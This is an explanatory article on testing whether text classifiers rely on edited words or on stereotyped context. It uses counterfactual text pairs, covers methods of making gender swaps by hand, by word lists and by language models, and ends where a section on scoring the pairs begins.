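# Testing whether text classifiers rely on edited words or on stereotyped context in counterfactual data

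## Edited words, context words and spurious correlations

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set, such as positive or negative for a film review, toxic or acceptable for an online comment, or nurse or physician for a short biography. Developers usually train it on labelled examples rather than write its rules by hand. Training strengthens its reliance on any pattern that helps predict the labels, including patterns that no reader would accept as a reason. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) gives the example of the word "Spielberg" in film reviews. The name expresses no opinion, but it is associated with the positive label, as "wonderful" is, because many Spielberg films got good reviews. A classifier that relies on the name may misjudge reviews of a bad Spielberg film.

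Accuracy on ordinary test data rarely reveals that a classifier relies on spurious correlations, because the test data usually come from the same source as the training data and contain the same correlations. A sharper test uses a counterfactual pair, which is a text and a second version in which someone has changed one property and left the rest alone. The edited words are those that differ between the versions, and the context words are those they share. If the classifier's outputs for the two versions differ, the edited words caused the change.

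The sentences "She comforted the patients and adjusted their pillows" and "He comforted the patients and adjusted their pillows" differ only in their first word. "She" and "He" are the edited words, and the rest is context. If the task is to classify the subject's gender, the correct label changes with the pronoun, and a good classifier changes its answer. If the task is to classify the subject's occupation, the answer should stay the same, because the person does the same work in both versions and only the context is evidence of what that work is. Whether a word is good evidence therefore depends on the task.

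The context words "comforting" and "pillows" make many readers think of a woman, and they probably appear with female pronouns in much written English. A stereotype cue is a context word or phrase that is associated with a social group in this way without naming it. If the gender classifier answers "female" for both versions, it may be relying on such cues instead of the pronoun, though a single pair cannot rule out simpler explanations, such as the classifier answering "female" to everything. If the occupation classifier answers "nurse" for "She" and "physician" for "He", the pronoun caused the change, since nothing else differed.

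A label-flipping edit changes the correct label, so a good classifier should change its answer. An attribute swap changes a property such as gender but not the correct label, so a good classifier should keep its answer. Changing "She" to "He" is a label-flipping edit when the task is to predict gender and an attribute swap when the task is to predict occupation. In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) collected label-flipping edits by asking crowd workers to make the opposite label apply, keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Programs can produce attribute swaps in bulk by exchanging gendered words, for example by changing "he" to "she" in "the doctor ran because he is late".

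An edit shows only one way to change a text's label, so the unedited context can't be assumed to be noise. In *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP*, He (2022) gives the example of "The book is good", which becomes negative when an editor inserts "not". The only edited word is "not", but "good" matters just as much, and another editor might have replaced it with "boring".

### The causal account

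Standard statistical learning does not distinguish between "Spielberg" and "wonderful", because both predict the label. Kaushik and colleagues therefore borrowed the distinction from the study of causes. They call an association spurious when it is due to confounding, for instance when a common cause lies behind both the feature and the label, and genuine when a direct or indirect causal path connects the two. In practice, a correlation between a feature and the label is spurious if it holds in the data but changing the feature would not change the correct label. For example, a favourable review is still favourable if another director's name replaces Spielberg's.

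*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes how such associations arise. One example is a classifier that uses the text of a product review to predict whether shoppers will vote it helpful. Suppose that books get more positive reviews than clothes, and that book buyers are also more likely to vote reviews helpful. Sentiment and helpfulness will then correlate through product type, without either affecting the other. But enthusiastic reviewers may also write longer reviews, and the extra detail does make those reviews more helpful. Real data can contain both this causal path and the confounding. Selection can also create associations. If a training set includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies but only excellent horror films reach that number, horror will be associated with quality in the training data.

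Sometimes the label itself causes the cue, a case that Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) treat separately from confounding and selection in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) recall a likely example in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*. In a dataset for which crowd workers wrote sentences contradicting a photo caption, "cat" and "sleeping" became signs of contradiction. Because the label influenced the choice of words, a narrow definition of "confounding" would not cover this problem. The imagined edit still reveals it, since replacing the cat with a horse will usually leave the contradiction in place.

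Veitch and colleagues also formalized the requirement that the answer stay the same, calling it counterfactual invariance. Let Z be the property that should not affect the answer, X the text, and X(z) the text as it would have read had Z been z and all else stayed fixed. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′, except with probability zero. When Z is gender, an attribute swap checks this condition on the occupation classifier, one pair of texts at a time.

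Counterfactual invariance to gender is a stricter condition than passing a pronoun swap. Someone writing about a male nurse might have chosen a verb other than "comforted", and changing only the pronoun does not capture that. An occupation classifier that ignores "She" entirely passes the swap, but it fails counterfactual invariance if it responds to phrases that writers use mostly for women.

Nobody can check the condition directly without edited texts, because each text exists in only one version. Veitch and colleagues derived weaker conditions that ordinary data can test, and these depend on the direction of causation. If the label causes the text, as a person's occupation shapes a biography, an invariant classifier's predictions must be independent of gender among people with the same occupation, so it must label male and female nurses "nurse" equally often. If the text causes the label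 and a common cause links the label to Z, the predictions must be independent of Z across all texts. These two requirements generally conflict, and choosing the wrong one can do harm. In one experiment, the language model BERT learned to pick out clothing products from Amazon reviews, and a training penalty for the wrong kind of dependence made it more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives. Even the right condition is necessary but not sufficient for invariance, because it concerns averages over groups, and a classifier can meet it while still changing its answer on individual texts.

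### Correlation in the data and reliance in the model

Reliance is the degree to which a trained classifier's output depends on a feature. Saying that a particular classifier predicts "nurse" from "she" is a claim about reliance. It is easy to confuse with two claims that are not: that "she" correlates with "nurse" in a collection of biographies, and that a model could learn to predict "nurse" from "she". Counting words in the training data is enough to establish the correlation, without any model.

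Researchers test whether a model could exploit a cue by training one on only the part of the input that contains it. The best-known case comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (neutral), which requires both sentences. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, trained the language model RoBERTa on SNLI, a collection of 570,000 such pairs, with the premises removed. It labelled 70% of the test pairs correctly, compared with about a third for guessing and 91% for a model trained on both sentences. Critics had often used partial-input results like the 70% to dismiss models that receive the whole input.

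Srikanth and Rudinger tested that inference with edits. They chose pairs that the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had got right, so that cues were likely to be present. They then rewrote the premise by hand until a different label was correct, leaving the hypothesis and its cues unchanged. A model that relied on the cues would have kept its old answer. The full model gave the new correct label on 76% to 90% of the pairs for five of the six kinds of label change, but on only 42% for the change from neutral to entailment. Each figure rests on 50 pairs, and the low one could reflect reliance on cues or a harder judgement. Srikanth and Rudinger concluded that a strong partial-input score is a warning sign but does not prove that a model relies on cues.

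The earlier evidence came from one model and two datasets. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extends the approach to more tasks and to models that learn from examples in a prompt. Its results are more mixed, and models trained on full inputs may still rely on partial-input cues, depending on the task and the data.

The strength of a feature's correlation with the label is also a poor guide to how much a model relies on it. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a model can extract it. They built artificial data in which one feature matched the label 90% of the time and another 85%, but scaled the weaker feature up to 64 times the size of the stronger one in the input. To measure reliance,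 they tested each trained network on 900 points covering the combinations of the two features, compared how closely its decisions tracked each feature, and subtracted the same quantity for a statistically optimal classifier. Nonlinear networks relied too heavily on the weaker, more available feature, but linear ones hardly did. An image network likewise favoured a large object over a small one that predicted the label better. These experiments did not use text, but the running example raises a similar concern, because "She" is the more reliable sign of gender but takes up only one word, while the stereotyped context fills the rest of the sentence.

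Evidence of reliance therefore has to come from the classifier's predictions. An easy first step is to look at real texts in which the cue points to the wrong label. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for discovering and verifying such cues, includes a screen of this kind. For the occupation classifier, it would mean taking biographies of physicians that contain "she" and checking whether the classifier mislabels them as "nurse" more often than it does biographies without "she". A higher rate is only suggestive, since the two groups of texts may differ in other ways, and *UNMASK* uses the screen only to choose which cues to test with counterfactual texts.

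Grunenwald and colleagues tested classifiers on data that reversed the correlation between gender and profession. From Bias in Bios, a corpus of 397,000 biographies, they drew two training sets in which the subject's gender matched the one typical of the profession in 99% and 80% of cases. In the test set it never matched. After ordinary training, a classifier of physicians and nurses scored 35.0% on that test set, worse than chance, so it must have been using gender or something close to it. Invariant risk minimization, a training method that penalises features whose relation to the label shifts between training sets, raised the score to 83.6%. Classifiers relied more on gender when there was less other evidence to distinguish the professions. After ordinary training, the average score was 28.3% over five pairs of similar professions and 58.4% over five dissimilar pairs such as DJ and nurse.

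That classifier was a single linear layer on top of a frozen language model from 2019, so the figures may not carry over to models that adapt all their layers to the task. The figures also concern gender as a whole, which a biography can signal through both pronouns and stereotyped phrasing. A test set that reverses both together cannot separate their effects, whereas a pronoun swap leaves the phrasing unchanged.

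### Which correlations count as spurious

Some words are easy to classify as spurious or genuine signs of a label. When Wang and Culotta had two annotators do this for sentiment and toxicity, the annotators agreed on 96% of the words. The dispute is over words that bear on the label only in combination with other words.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) make the broadest claim in *Competency Problems*. They argue that no single word should carry information about the label in a language understanding task, so every correlation between a word and the label is spurious. This applies even to "amazing", which is associated with praise in real reviews, because a competent reader knows that it also appears in negated and sarcastic sentences and judges the whole review. Gardner and colleagues accept that using the correlation is helpful if the aim is only to classify reviews accurately, but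 they object to treating the result as evidence of understanding.

"Competency Problems" traces spurious correlations between words and labels to bias in how people collect data. In its model, a person draws examples from an unbiased source with two labels and, when a given word appears with the "wrong" label, discards the example with probability r. Among the remaining examples that contain the word, the share with the favoured label is 1/(2 − r), which is a half when r is 0 and two thirds when r is 0.5. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change this bias but makes it easier to detect. The test statistic is z = (p̂ − p₀)/√(p₀(1 − p₀)/n), where p̂ is the observed share, p₀ the share expected without bias and n the number of occurrences. With p₀ at 0.5, a word that takes the favoured label 55% of the time scores 1 after 100 occurrences and 10 after 10,000. On SNLI the test flagged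 even "for" and "to". By the same standard, the link between "She" and the label "female" is an artifact, even though "She" is the one word that a gender classifier ought to follow.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, examines the assumption with a toy grammar for sentences such as "The pizza was not too greasy". Suppose reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, so that 80% of the pizza sentences are positive. "Pizza" then predicts the sentiment, although replacing it with "sushi" in any given sentence does not change the sentiment. Now suppose instead that "was delicious", "was not disappointing", "was disappointing" and "was not delicious" occur equally often. "Not" and each adjective appear in as many positive sentences as negative ones, so every word meets Gardner's standard, yet inserting "not" or changing the adjective flips the label. Whether a word correlates with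 the label therefore does not determine whether changing the word changes the label. Eisenstein adds that such perfect balance would be extremely rare in a larger grammar. If nearly every word fails the standard, it cannot identify the ones to worry about, and Eisenstein would focus instead on words that correlate with the label but can be changed without affecting it.

Schwartz and Stanovsky accept much of Gardner's reasoning but argue that balancing, taken far enough, leaves a model nothing to learn. Suppose a training set labels "very good" and "not bad" as positive, and "very bad" and "not good" as negative. Each single word is balanced, but a model can memorise the two-word phrases and then fail on "not very good". The curators must therefore balance pairs of words as well, then longer combinations, and nothing is left to learn once they have balanced every combination up to the length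 of the longest text. Schwartz and Stanovsky also object that some correlations encode common knowledge, which readers fall back on when a text leaves things out. If a sentence begins "The worker comforted the patients", a guess of "female" by the gender classifier would be such a fallback. They defend fallbacks as part of understanding language, but also recommend that models abstain or ask when the text gives too little information.

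*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of spurious feature. Some, such as the film title "Titanic" in a review, are irrelevant to the label and should not affect a model's prediction. Others, such as negation, are necessary in many sentences, because the label would be different without them, but not sufficient, because the same "not" can appear in praise or blame. A model should use negation, but only together with the words around it. Both kinds can correlate with the label through confounding. Negation often does so in addition to its causal role, because crowd workers who need a contradiction tend to negate the premise. The two kinds need different tests. An evaluator can change "Titanic" and check that the prediction stays the same. Changing "not" should often change the prediction, so to detect over-reliance on it, the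 evaluator has to keep "not" fixed and vary the words around it.

Researchers rarely define spurious correlations in causal terms. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found a causal definition in 12 of them (4%). More often, researchers called a correlation spurious because it fails to generalise to new data (44%), is irrelevant to the task (36%), does social harm (28%) or is one that a human would not use (18%), with some papers giving several of these reasons. These reasons lead to different judgements of the occupation classifier. The correlation between "she" and "nurse" may well hold in next year's biographies and in another country's, so a researcher who cares only about generalisation has little reason to object to it. A researcher who cares about harm to male nurses and female physicians would object,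 as would anyone who applies the causal test, because the pronoun does not change the job. Eisenstein argues that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the task. An evaluator has to supply that knowledge by deciding, before editing any text, which changes ought to change its label.

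## Writing and checking the edited texts

After deciding which changes should alter the label, an evaluator can have people revise the texts by hand, use a program to swap words from a list or fill in templates, or instruct a language model to rewrite them. These methods differ in cost and in the mistakes they tend to produce. If the second text of a pair differs from the first in an unintended way, or if its correct label is not the one the evaluator assumed, the classifier's two answers are hard to interpret.

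### Revision by hand

Label-flipping edits are hard to automate because there are many ways to turn praise into criticism. Kaushik and colleagues hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They took film reviews from IMDb, removed the longest fifth to keep the editing manageable, and sampled 2,500 of the rest, half of them positive. They gave each review to two workers, with the three instructions already described.

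The researchers read every revision over four weeks and rejected about 2% because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam. They approved neither revision for 60 reviews, which left 2,440 pairs. Each revision took about five minutes and paid $0.65. The study cost $10,778 in total, including a second collection for natural language inference, in which workers rewrote only the premise or only the hypothesis. Three workers from a separate group checked the new label for each of these pairs, and the researchers discarded about 9% of this data.

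The film revisions fell into eight common patterns. A word list might produce some of these, such as replacing "captivating" with "mind numbing", inserting an adjective or changing a rating from 3 stars to 8, but the others need a human writer. One worker turned a fact into a disappointed hope by changing a world that "is fantastic" to one that "is supposed to be fantastic". Another put sarcastic quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic". Workers also added damning asides, weakened praise with qualifiers ("only slightly more intriguing") and described the same plot from a less generous point of view.

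Two people rarely edit a review in the same places. Kaushik and colleagues marked the positions each editor had changed and divided the number that both had changed by the number that at least one had changed. This overlap was 42% for reviews of up to 50 words and punctuation marks, 16% for the longest, and 26% overall. The low overlap supports He's point that an edit shows only one way to change a label.

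Editing also leaves traces that a classifier can detect. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell revised film reviews from originals, it was right 77.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The inference data showed little evidence of such traces. BERT scored 65% and 70% there, and always answering "revised" would have scored 67% because two texts in three were revisions. In the film reviews, though, a classifier could respond to traces of editing rather than to the new sentiment. Revising positive and negative reviews in equal numbers prevents the traces from predicting the label. It also helps to have the same editors make some changes that should not affect the label, and to measure how often the classifier changes its answer anyway.

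### Swapping words from a list

Attribute swaps are easier to automate, at least for gender in English, where a fairly short list covers most of the explicitly gendered words. Lu and colleagues introduced a method in 2018 in which a program exchanges the words in 124 gendered pairs. Swapping words correctly requires some grammar, because "her teacher was proud of her" has to become "his teacher was proud of him". Swapping them in Spanish requires more, since articles and adjectives agree with the noun.

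*Matriarchy Classics* (2026) applies such rules to whole novels. It argues for rules over a language model on the grounds that a program cannot alter words the rules do not cover, so the only possible errors are gendered words it misses. In *The Great Gatsby*, reviewers who read the whole text corrected about 38 of 3,407 sentences by hand. In *Pride and Prejudice*, they corrected about 15 of 7,104 but read only excerpts, so the lower rate may not mean fewer errors. Some corrections involved cues that no pronoun list would contain, such as a mention of cheekbones in a passage about shaving.

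The guarantee against unwanted changes holds only if the rules never apply to a word in the wrong sense. In *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, Tokpo and Calders (2023) applied a popular word list to real biographies. When a woman's biography was changed to a man's, "Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" became "Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". The list also lacked "herself", so a programmer renamed Anthony discovered his passion "after teaching herself some Python".

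First names are the most common cue that swaps miss. Lu and colleagues' improved program skipped gendered words that referred to a named person, because swapping them would have produced passages in which Elizabeth is "he" and a king. In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) objected that this leaves the association between gender and stereotype untouched in sentences such as "Tom ... He is a successful and powerful executive". They wanted to remove gender bias from word embeddings, the numerical representations of words that a model learns from text, but the problem is just as serious in testing. If an evaluator changes "She" to "He" in a biography of Elizabeth and the gender classifier still predicts "female", it may be relying on the name, so the result is not evidence that it relies on stereotyped context.

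Hall Maudslay and colleagues therefore swapped names as well, using fixed pairs. They used US Social Security records to plot each first name by how many people of its main gender and how many of the other gender have had it. An algorithm then paired male names with female ones so that the total distance between partners was as small as possible. This takes account of both frequency and how strongly a name indicates gender. Matching on frequency alone might pair John with Taylor, which many men are also called, so the swap would often fail to change the gender. If the algorithm considered only gender, it might pair James with Sybil, a name so rare that it would become a new sign of masculine contexts. They paired the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender and used name-recognition software to avoid swapping the noun "rose" or the verb "mark". Of the methods they compared, only those that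 included name swapping substantially reduced the tendency of stereotyped words to cluster by gender in the embeddings.

Names suggest age and ethnicity as well as gender, and a classifier may react to an unfamiliar name whatever gender it implies. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that judge how urgently emergency patients need care, separates these effects with three kinds of swap. One changes the stated gender but keeps the name ("Keisha, 59-year-old male"), one replaces the name with another from the same gender and racial group (Keisha becomes Aaliyah), and the main one changes both gender and name. A drawback of the first is that a model may respond to how unusual it is for a man to be called Keisha. The audit also repeats identical queries, because a model's answers can vary between runs even at settings that should make them constant.

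Xie, Kocijan and colleagues (2023) built the same control into every item of *Counter-GAP*, a test of pronoun resolution (deciding whom a pronoun refers to). They took passages from fiction that mention two men and two women. For each passage they made one version in which the two men exchange names and so do the two women, and two more in which men and women exchange roles. The first version shows how often a model's success depends on names alone. All four models tested, built on BERT and SpanBERT, were significantly less consistent when men and women exchanged roles than when names were exchanged within each gender, so names did not account for all of the inconsistency.

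Automatic scores do little to reveal the errors that swapping leaves behind, so someone has to read a sample of the edits. Tokpo and Calders trained a model to produce more natural swaps and compared it with the word list on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. The average was 59.7 for their model and 59.8 for the list that produced the "Spinster of Accountancy", against 56.6 for the original biographies. They also used a BERT classifier to check whether the gender had changed. A simple swap that apparently left first names unchanged scored highest on the biographies, at 99.1%.

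### Rewriting by a language model

Many texts refer to a group only indirectly, so they contain no words from a list that could be swapped. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) used a language model to edit such texts. To test whether a toxicity classifier penalises online comments for mentioning particular groups, they gave Google's LaMDA harmless comments with instructions such as "make this not about Muslims". In one case it changed a remark about headscarves and Muslim women into one about yarmulkes and Jewish men. The model produced up to 16 rewrites per comment. From those that no longer seemed to refer to the group, a program selected the one most similar to the original.

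Human raters then answered questions about each edit. Is it fluent and consistent? Does it refer to the group explicitly, implicitly or not at all? Should it have the same label as the original? How similar is its meaning to the original's, on a scale from 0 to 4? The raters' guidelines illustrate the scale with a comment whose writer asks how people would feel about opening a meeting with a Muslim prayer to Allah.

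| Score | What the edit does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Removes the reference and changes nothing else | "opening a meeting with a prayer" |
| 3 | Substitutes a similar or neutral idea, or rewords slightly | "a Christian prayer to God" |
| 2 | Makes a further change or alters the meaning | "a brief political statement" |
| 1 | Makes major changes beyond those needed | "What's all this about meetings and prayers?" |
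| 0 | Produces an unrelated text | "By the banks of the Seine." |

An edit counted as good if it was fluent, no longer referred to the group, kept its label and scored at least 2 for meaning. This threshold is lenient enough to admit the "political statement". That leniency is acceptable for a first search for problems, but not for attributing a changed answer to one word. Evaluators who want strict pairs can raise the threshold.

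On comments about Islam, swapping words from a list produced good edits 84.5% of the time, compared with 62.3% for the language model, 33.0% for deleting the listed words, and 10.5% for Polyjuice, a general-purpose text editor built on the older model GPT-2. The language model's edits failed mainly because they left some reference to Islam in place. Word swapping did less well on comments about Jewish, transgender and gay people, with success rates between 35% and 50%. This was about the same as the language model, though each group had only 20 comments. One difficulty is that people rarely name a majority, so changing "transgender athletes" to "cisgender athletes" still brings transgender people to mind.

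The choice of method also affected how much bias the edits revealed. Among good edits of the comments about Islam, the classifier's toxicity score fell by an average of 0.08 after a list swap, 0.15 after a model rewrite and 0.17 after deletion. Fryer and colleagues suspect that the classifier treats all mentions of religion as somewhat toxic, which a swap from Islam to Christianity would conceal.

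Language models can also make unrequested changes. In an early trial, Fryer and colleagues' prompt contained worked examples about transgender people, including one about a weightlifter from New Zealand. The rewrites of 100 other comments then included 31 references to weightlifters and 22 to New Zealand. When the prompt used general examples instead, the rewrites included no such references. Today's models follow instructions far better than LaMDA did, but researchers still specify what to change and what to leave. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which tests medical advice from language models, instructs its editing model to swap easily missed cues, such as the "28F" that Reddit users write to give their age and sex, and to keep all other medical content exactly as written.

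The most complete recent protocol comes from Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, who edited biographies of attorneys and paralegals from the Bias in Bios corpus. They wanted to cancel a classifier's reliance on gender by averaging its predictions over male and female versions of each text. The language model Claude Opus made three kinds of edit:

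- A flip changes every signal of the subject's gender, including pronouns, gendered nouns, titles such as "Mrs", first names and even names inside e-mail addresses.
- A neutralizing edit removes those signals, using "they" for the pronouns and an initial for the first name.
- A scrub rephrases the words "attorney", "lawyer" and "paralegal", which would give the answer away, without putting another job title in their place.

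The editor had to leave everything else unchanged, including awkward phrasing, and could say that an edit wasn't feasible. A second model, Claude Sonnet, then judged each rewrite, seeing only the input text, the rewrite and the target. If the rewrite failed, Opus had one chance to correct it before Sonnet judged it again. Every rewrite also had to pass five automatic checks: the text had changed, no profession word remained, the gender markers a program could detect matched the target, the length was between 0.75 and 1.30 times the original, and no forbidden job title had appeared. The researchers discarded any rewrite that failed.

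The automatic checks take little compute and catch gross errors, but they would miss a change from "comforted" to "examined". Only the judge could catch that, and it may overlook the same things as the editor because the same company makes both models. Discarding failed edits also limits the test set to paralegals whose biographies the editor could render as male, female and neutral, which excludes people whose life stories involve their gender in ways that are hard to edit.

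Matton and colleagues included equal numbers of edited biographies for paralegals and attorneys, to prevent a classifier from recognising paralegals by traces of editing like those Kaushik and colleagues found. Balancing the data set would otherwise have required many edited biographies of paralegals and few of attorneys, because male paralegals are scarce in the corpus (173 against 973 women in the training portion).

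### Implausible texts and changed labels

An edit can follow every instruction and still produce a text that could not be true. *EQUITRIAGE* left 22 patient descriptions out of its pairs because they involved pregnancy or conditions such as prostate and ovarian complaints. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) instructs a language model to reject swaps such as "The man is pregnant", as well as ungrammatical ones. Fryer and colleagues' raters had to reject "Christians want to impose sharia law on the country" as inconsistent. If a classifier changes its answer on such a text, it may be reacting to the oddity rather than the group.

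Rewriting a text to make an edit plausible can change more than the edited words. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) studies whom models blame in accounts of personal conflicts, and uses a model to rewrite the accounts with different genders. One example in its prompt is narrated by a man whose pregnant wife complains of exhaustion until his sister tells her to stop. When the narrator becomes a woman, her husband cannot be pregnant, so the narrator becomes the pregnant one and her brother tells her to stop complaining. The new story makes sense, but the narrator is now part of the quarrel, which could itself change the model's verdict. The prompt is more conservative in other cases, telling the model to leave the gender of bystanders unchanged and to reply "shift not logical" when the conflict makes sense for only one gender. For a test of reliance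 on single words, dropping the story is usually safer than repairing it.

An attribute swap can also change the correct label, which is harder to notice. Fryer and colleagues found that many comments are toxic only because they contain a slur. Replacing the slur makes such a comment acceptable, so a good classifier should change its answer. An evaluator who assumed that the label had stayed the same would mistake this change for bias. Fryer and colleagues avoided the problem by using only comments that at most 10% of annotators had considered toxic. This works for finding harmless comments that a classifier wrongly flags, but it rules out studying toxic ones.

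Someone has to label the edited text again, because the classifier's output doesn't show whether the label or the classifier's answer is wrong when the two disagree. Xie and colleagues had three annotators resolve the pronoun in every version of every passage and point out contradictions of common knowledge. If the majority answer differed between any of a passage's four versions, the researchers discarded all four. After they also removed passages about real people and balanced the genders, 1,002 of the 2,585 original passages remained.

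### Incidental wording in templates and benchmarks

A template is a sentence with blanks, such as "[Person] is feeling [emotion] due to the situation". A program can fill it with thousands of combinations, all grammatical and without stray names or pronouns, but thousands of pairs may then share a single context. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded templates from earlier research by hand, keeping their meaning, and had a small group of specialists check the new versions. They then tested whether a sentiment classifier built on RoBERTa scored sentences about men and women differently. The result changed for 13 of 40 rewordings. A significant difference disappeared in nine cases, appeared in three and reversed in one.

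The effect was larger when RoBERTa filled in a missing word. With the template "[Target] is [attribute]", it associated 22% of positive traits more strongly with men than with women. Changing "is" to "was" raised the share to 67%, and changing it to "can be described as" lowered the share to 6%.

Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) found in *The Tail Wagging the Dog* that such changes also alter which model looks most biased. They used WinoGender, which tests how models decide whom a pronoun refers to in sentences about people in various occupations. The bias score is the share of sentence pairs on which a model's answer changes with the pronoun's gender. SpanBERT looked less biased than a small question-answering model on the original sentences, but more biased when they added an irrelevant clause such as "who just returned from the beach" after the second person. In BiasNLI, which tests whether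 models infer a person's gender from an occupation, making the verbs negative moved one model's score from 41.64 to 13.40 and changed its rank relative to RoBERTa. Even drawing a different random tenth of the occupations could change the ranking of some models.

Within each pair, the edited words still caused the difference. The mistake is to generalise from one phrasing to the model's behaviour as a whole. Researchers can avoid this by using many contexts and reporting how much the result varies between them.

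With recent models, rewording a prompt can also change how often the model refuses to answer. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) asked two closed commercial models to rate places on qualities such as the residents' intelligence, and repeated part of the test with four rewordings. Neither model was less biased only under the original wording, a pattern that would have suggested training on the test. But reversing the rating scale raised GPT-6 Luna's refusals to rate intelligence from 10% to 61% of locations given as coordinates. If the calculation excludes refusals, the results for two wordings may cover different sets of places.

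Crowd workers wrote the two best-known collections of paired stereotypes, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. StereoSet pairs change one descriptive word, as in "The male is strong" and "The male is weak", while CrowS-Pairs items change the group, as in "Women don't know how to drive" and "Men don't know how to drive". In both, the score is the share of pairs in which a language model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped version, and 50% is supposed to mean no bias. Many items are faulty, and a 2021 audit by Blodgett and colleagues accepted only 3% of the CrowS-Pairs samples.

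Pikuliak, Beňová and Bachratý (2023), in *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures*, argue that flawless items would not be enough. They rewrote StereoSet's gender pairs to describe the opposite gender, so that the stereotype no longer applied. RoBERTa preferred the "stereotyped" word in 71% of the original pairs and 64% of these controls, and its scores on the two sets correlated at 0.95. This is partly because the stereotyped words are often more common in English. CrowS-Pairs had a similar weakness. When the researchers reversed the stereotype, for example by changing "weak" to "strong" for both women and men, the new scores still correlated with the old ones at 0.76.

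The StereoSet controls scored consistently lower than the originals, so some bias probably remains once the incidental preferences are removed. Pikuliak and colleagues propose measuring this remaining bias by subtracting the control's score from the original's. On the gender items, the corrected score had the same direction as StereoSet's own score in only 56% of cases.

*WarBias* (2026), a benchmark of stereotypes about veterans and people displaced by war, has a similar problem. Its counter-stereotypes are longer than its stereotypes in 84% of cases. Summing the words' log-probabilities favours the shorter stereotype, while averaging them favours the longer counter-stereotype, so the choice of formula can decide the result. The benchmark compares each sentence with a version about a neutral group before scoring it.

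Researchers disagree about whether to keep using the older collections. Pikuliak and colleagues advise against them and prefer tests on the task a model will perform. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) still calls CrowS-Pairs a sound probe but warns that some measures applied to it are sensitive to single words. For example, a sentiment lexicon rates the sentences about poor people as more negative largely because of the word "poor". *RobustDebias* (2026) acknowledges the noise in CrowS-Pairs but includes it because it is still widely used. Wide use is a reasonable ground for reporting a comparable score, but it does not address the result with control groups, and a score without such controls is weak evidence of bias.

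### A checklist for the running example

An evaluator might start from "She comforted the patients and adjusted their pillows" to test whether classifiers rely on the pronoun or the context.

1. Write down the correct labels before editing. With "He", the gender label changes and the occupation label does not.
2. Look for every signal of the subject's gender. Here "She" is the only one, since "their" refers to the patients. If the text went on to mention "Elizabeth" or "herself", those words would have to change too.
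3. Compare the two versions word by word. "He examined the patients and adjusted their pillows" fails, because it also removes the stereotype cue "comforted". If the gender classifier then answers "male", either change could be the reason.
4. Read the edited version by itself. A man comforting patients is unremarkable. If the original added that she went into labour during the shift, discard the pair.
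5. Have people who have not seen the original label the edited version. For gender this is straightforward. For occupation, readers may themselves guess "physician" for a man, so if a record gives the person's real job, use the record.
6. Make a control edit that should change neither label, such as "She comforted the patients and straightened their pillows". If the classifier's answer changes as often after edits like this as after a pronoun swap, the pronoun result means little.
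7. Use many other sentences, with different verbs and settings, and start from "He" as often as from "She". Otherwise every edited text is about a man, and the classifier's response to men is impossible to separate from its response to editing.
8. Keep count of the pairs discarded at each step, with the reasons. If most of the losses are texts about childbirth or single-sex wards, the remaining pairs say little about how the classifier handles such texts.

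## Scoring the pairs

The evaluator runs the classifier on both texts of each pair and summarizes the answers in a few numbers. How to interpret those numbers depends on whether the edits changed the correct label.

### Accuracy on originals and edited texts

The simplest score is accuracy, calculated separately for the original and edited texts. It is most informative for label-flipping edits, because a classifier that ignores the edited words will label only one text of each pair correctly. Kaushik and colleagues trained five kinds of sentiment classifier on 1,707 original film reviews, then tested them on 488 other reviews and on the crowd workers' revisions of those 488.

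| Classifier | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on revisions | Pairs given the same label twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (support vector machine) | 80.0% | 51.0% | 29% to 69% |
| Naive Bayes | 74.9% | 47.3% | 28% to 78% |
| Bi-LSTM | 79.3% | 55.7% | 24% to 65% |
| ELMo | 81.9% | 66.7% | 15% to 51% |
| BERT | 87.4% | 82.2% | 5% to 30% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, as explained below. The linear model and naive Bayes weigh individual words regardless of order, and they did about as well as guessing on the revisions. The Bi-LSTM is a small neural network that processes words in sequence, and the ELMo model adds word representations learned from a large amount of other text. BERT, which also learned from a large amount of other text first, lost only about five points. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that the patterns peculiar to film reviews may not have held in that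 text.

More training data from the same source did not solve the problem. With 19,000 original reviews, the linear model reached 87.8% on the originals and 60.9% on the revisions, so the gap barely narrowed. Naive Bayes fell to 42.8% on the revisions.

### What two accuracies imply about the pairs

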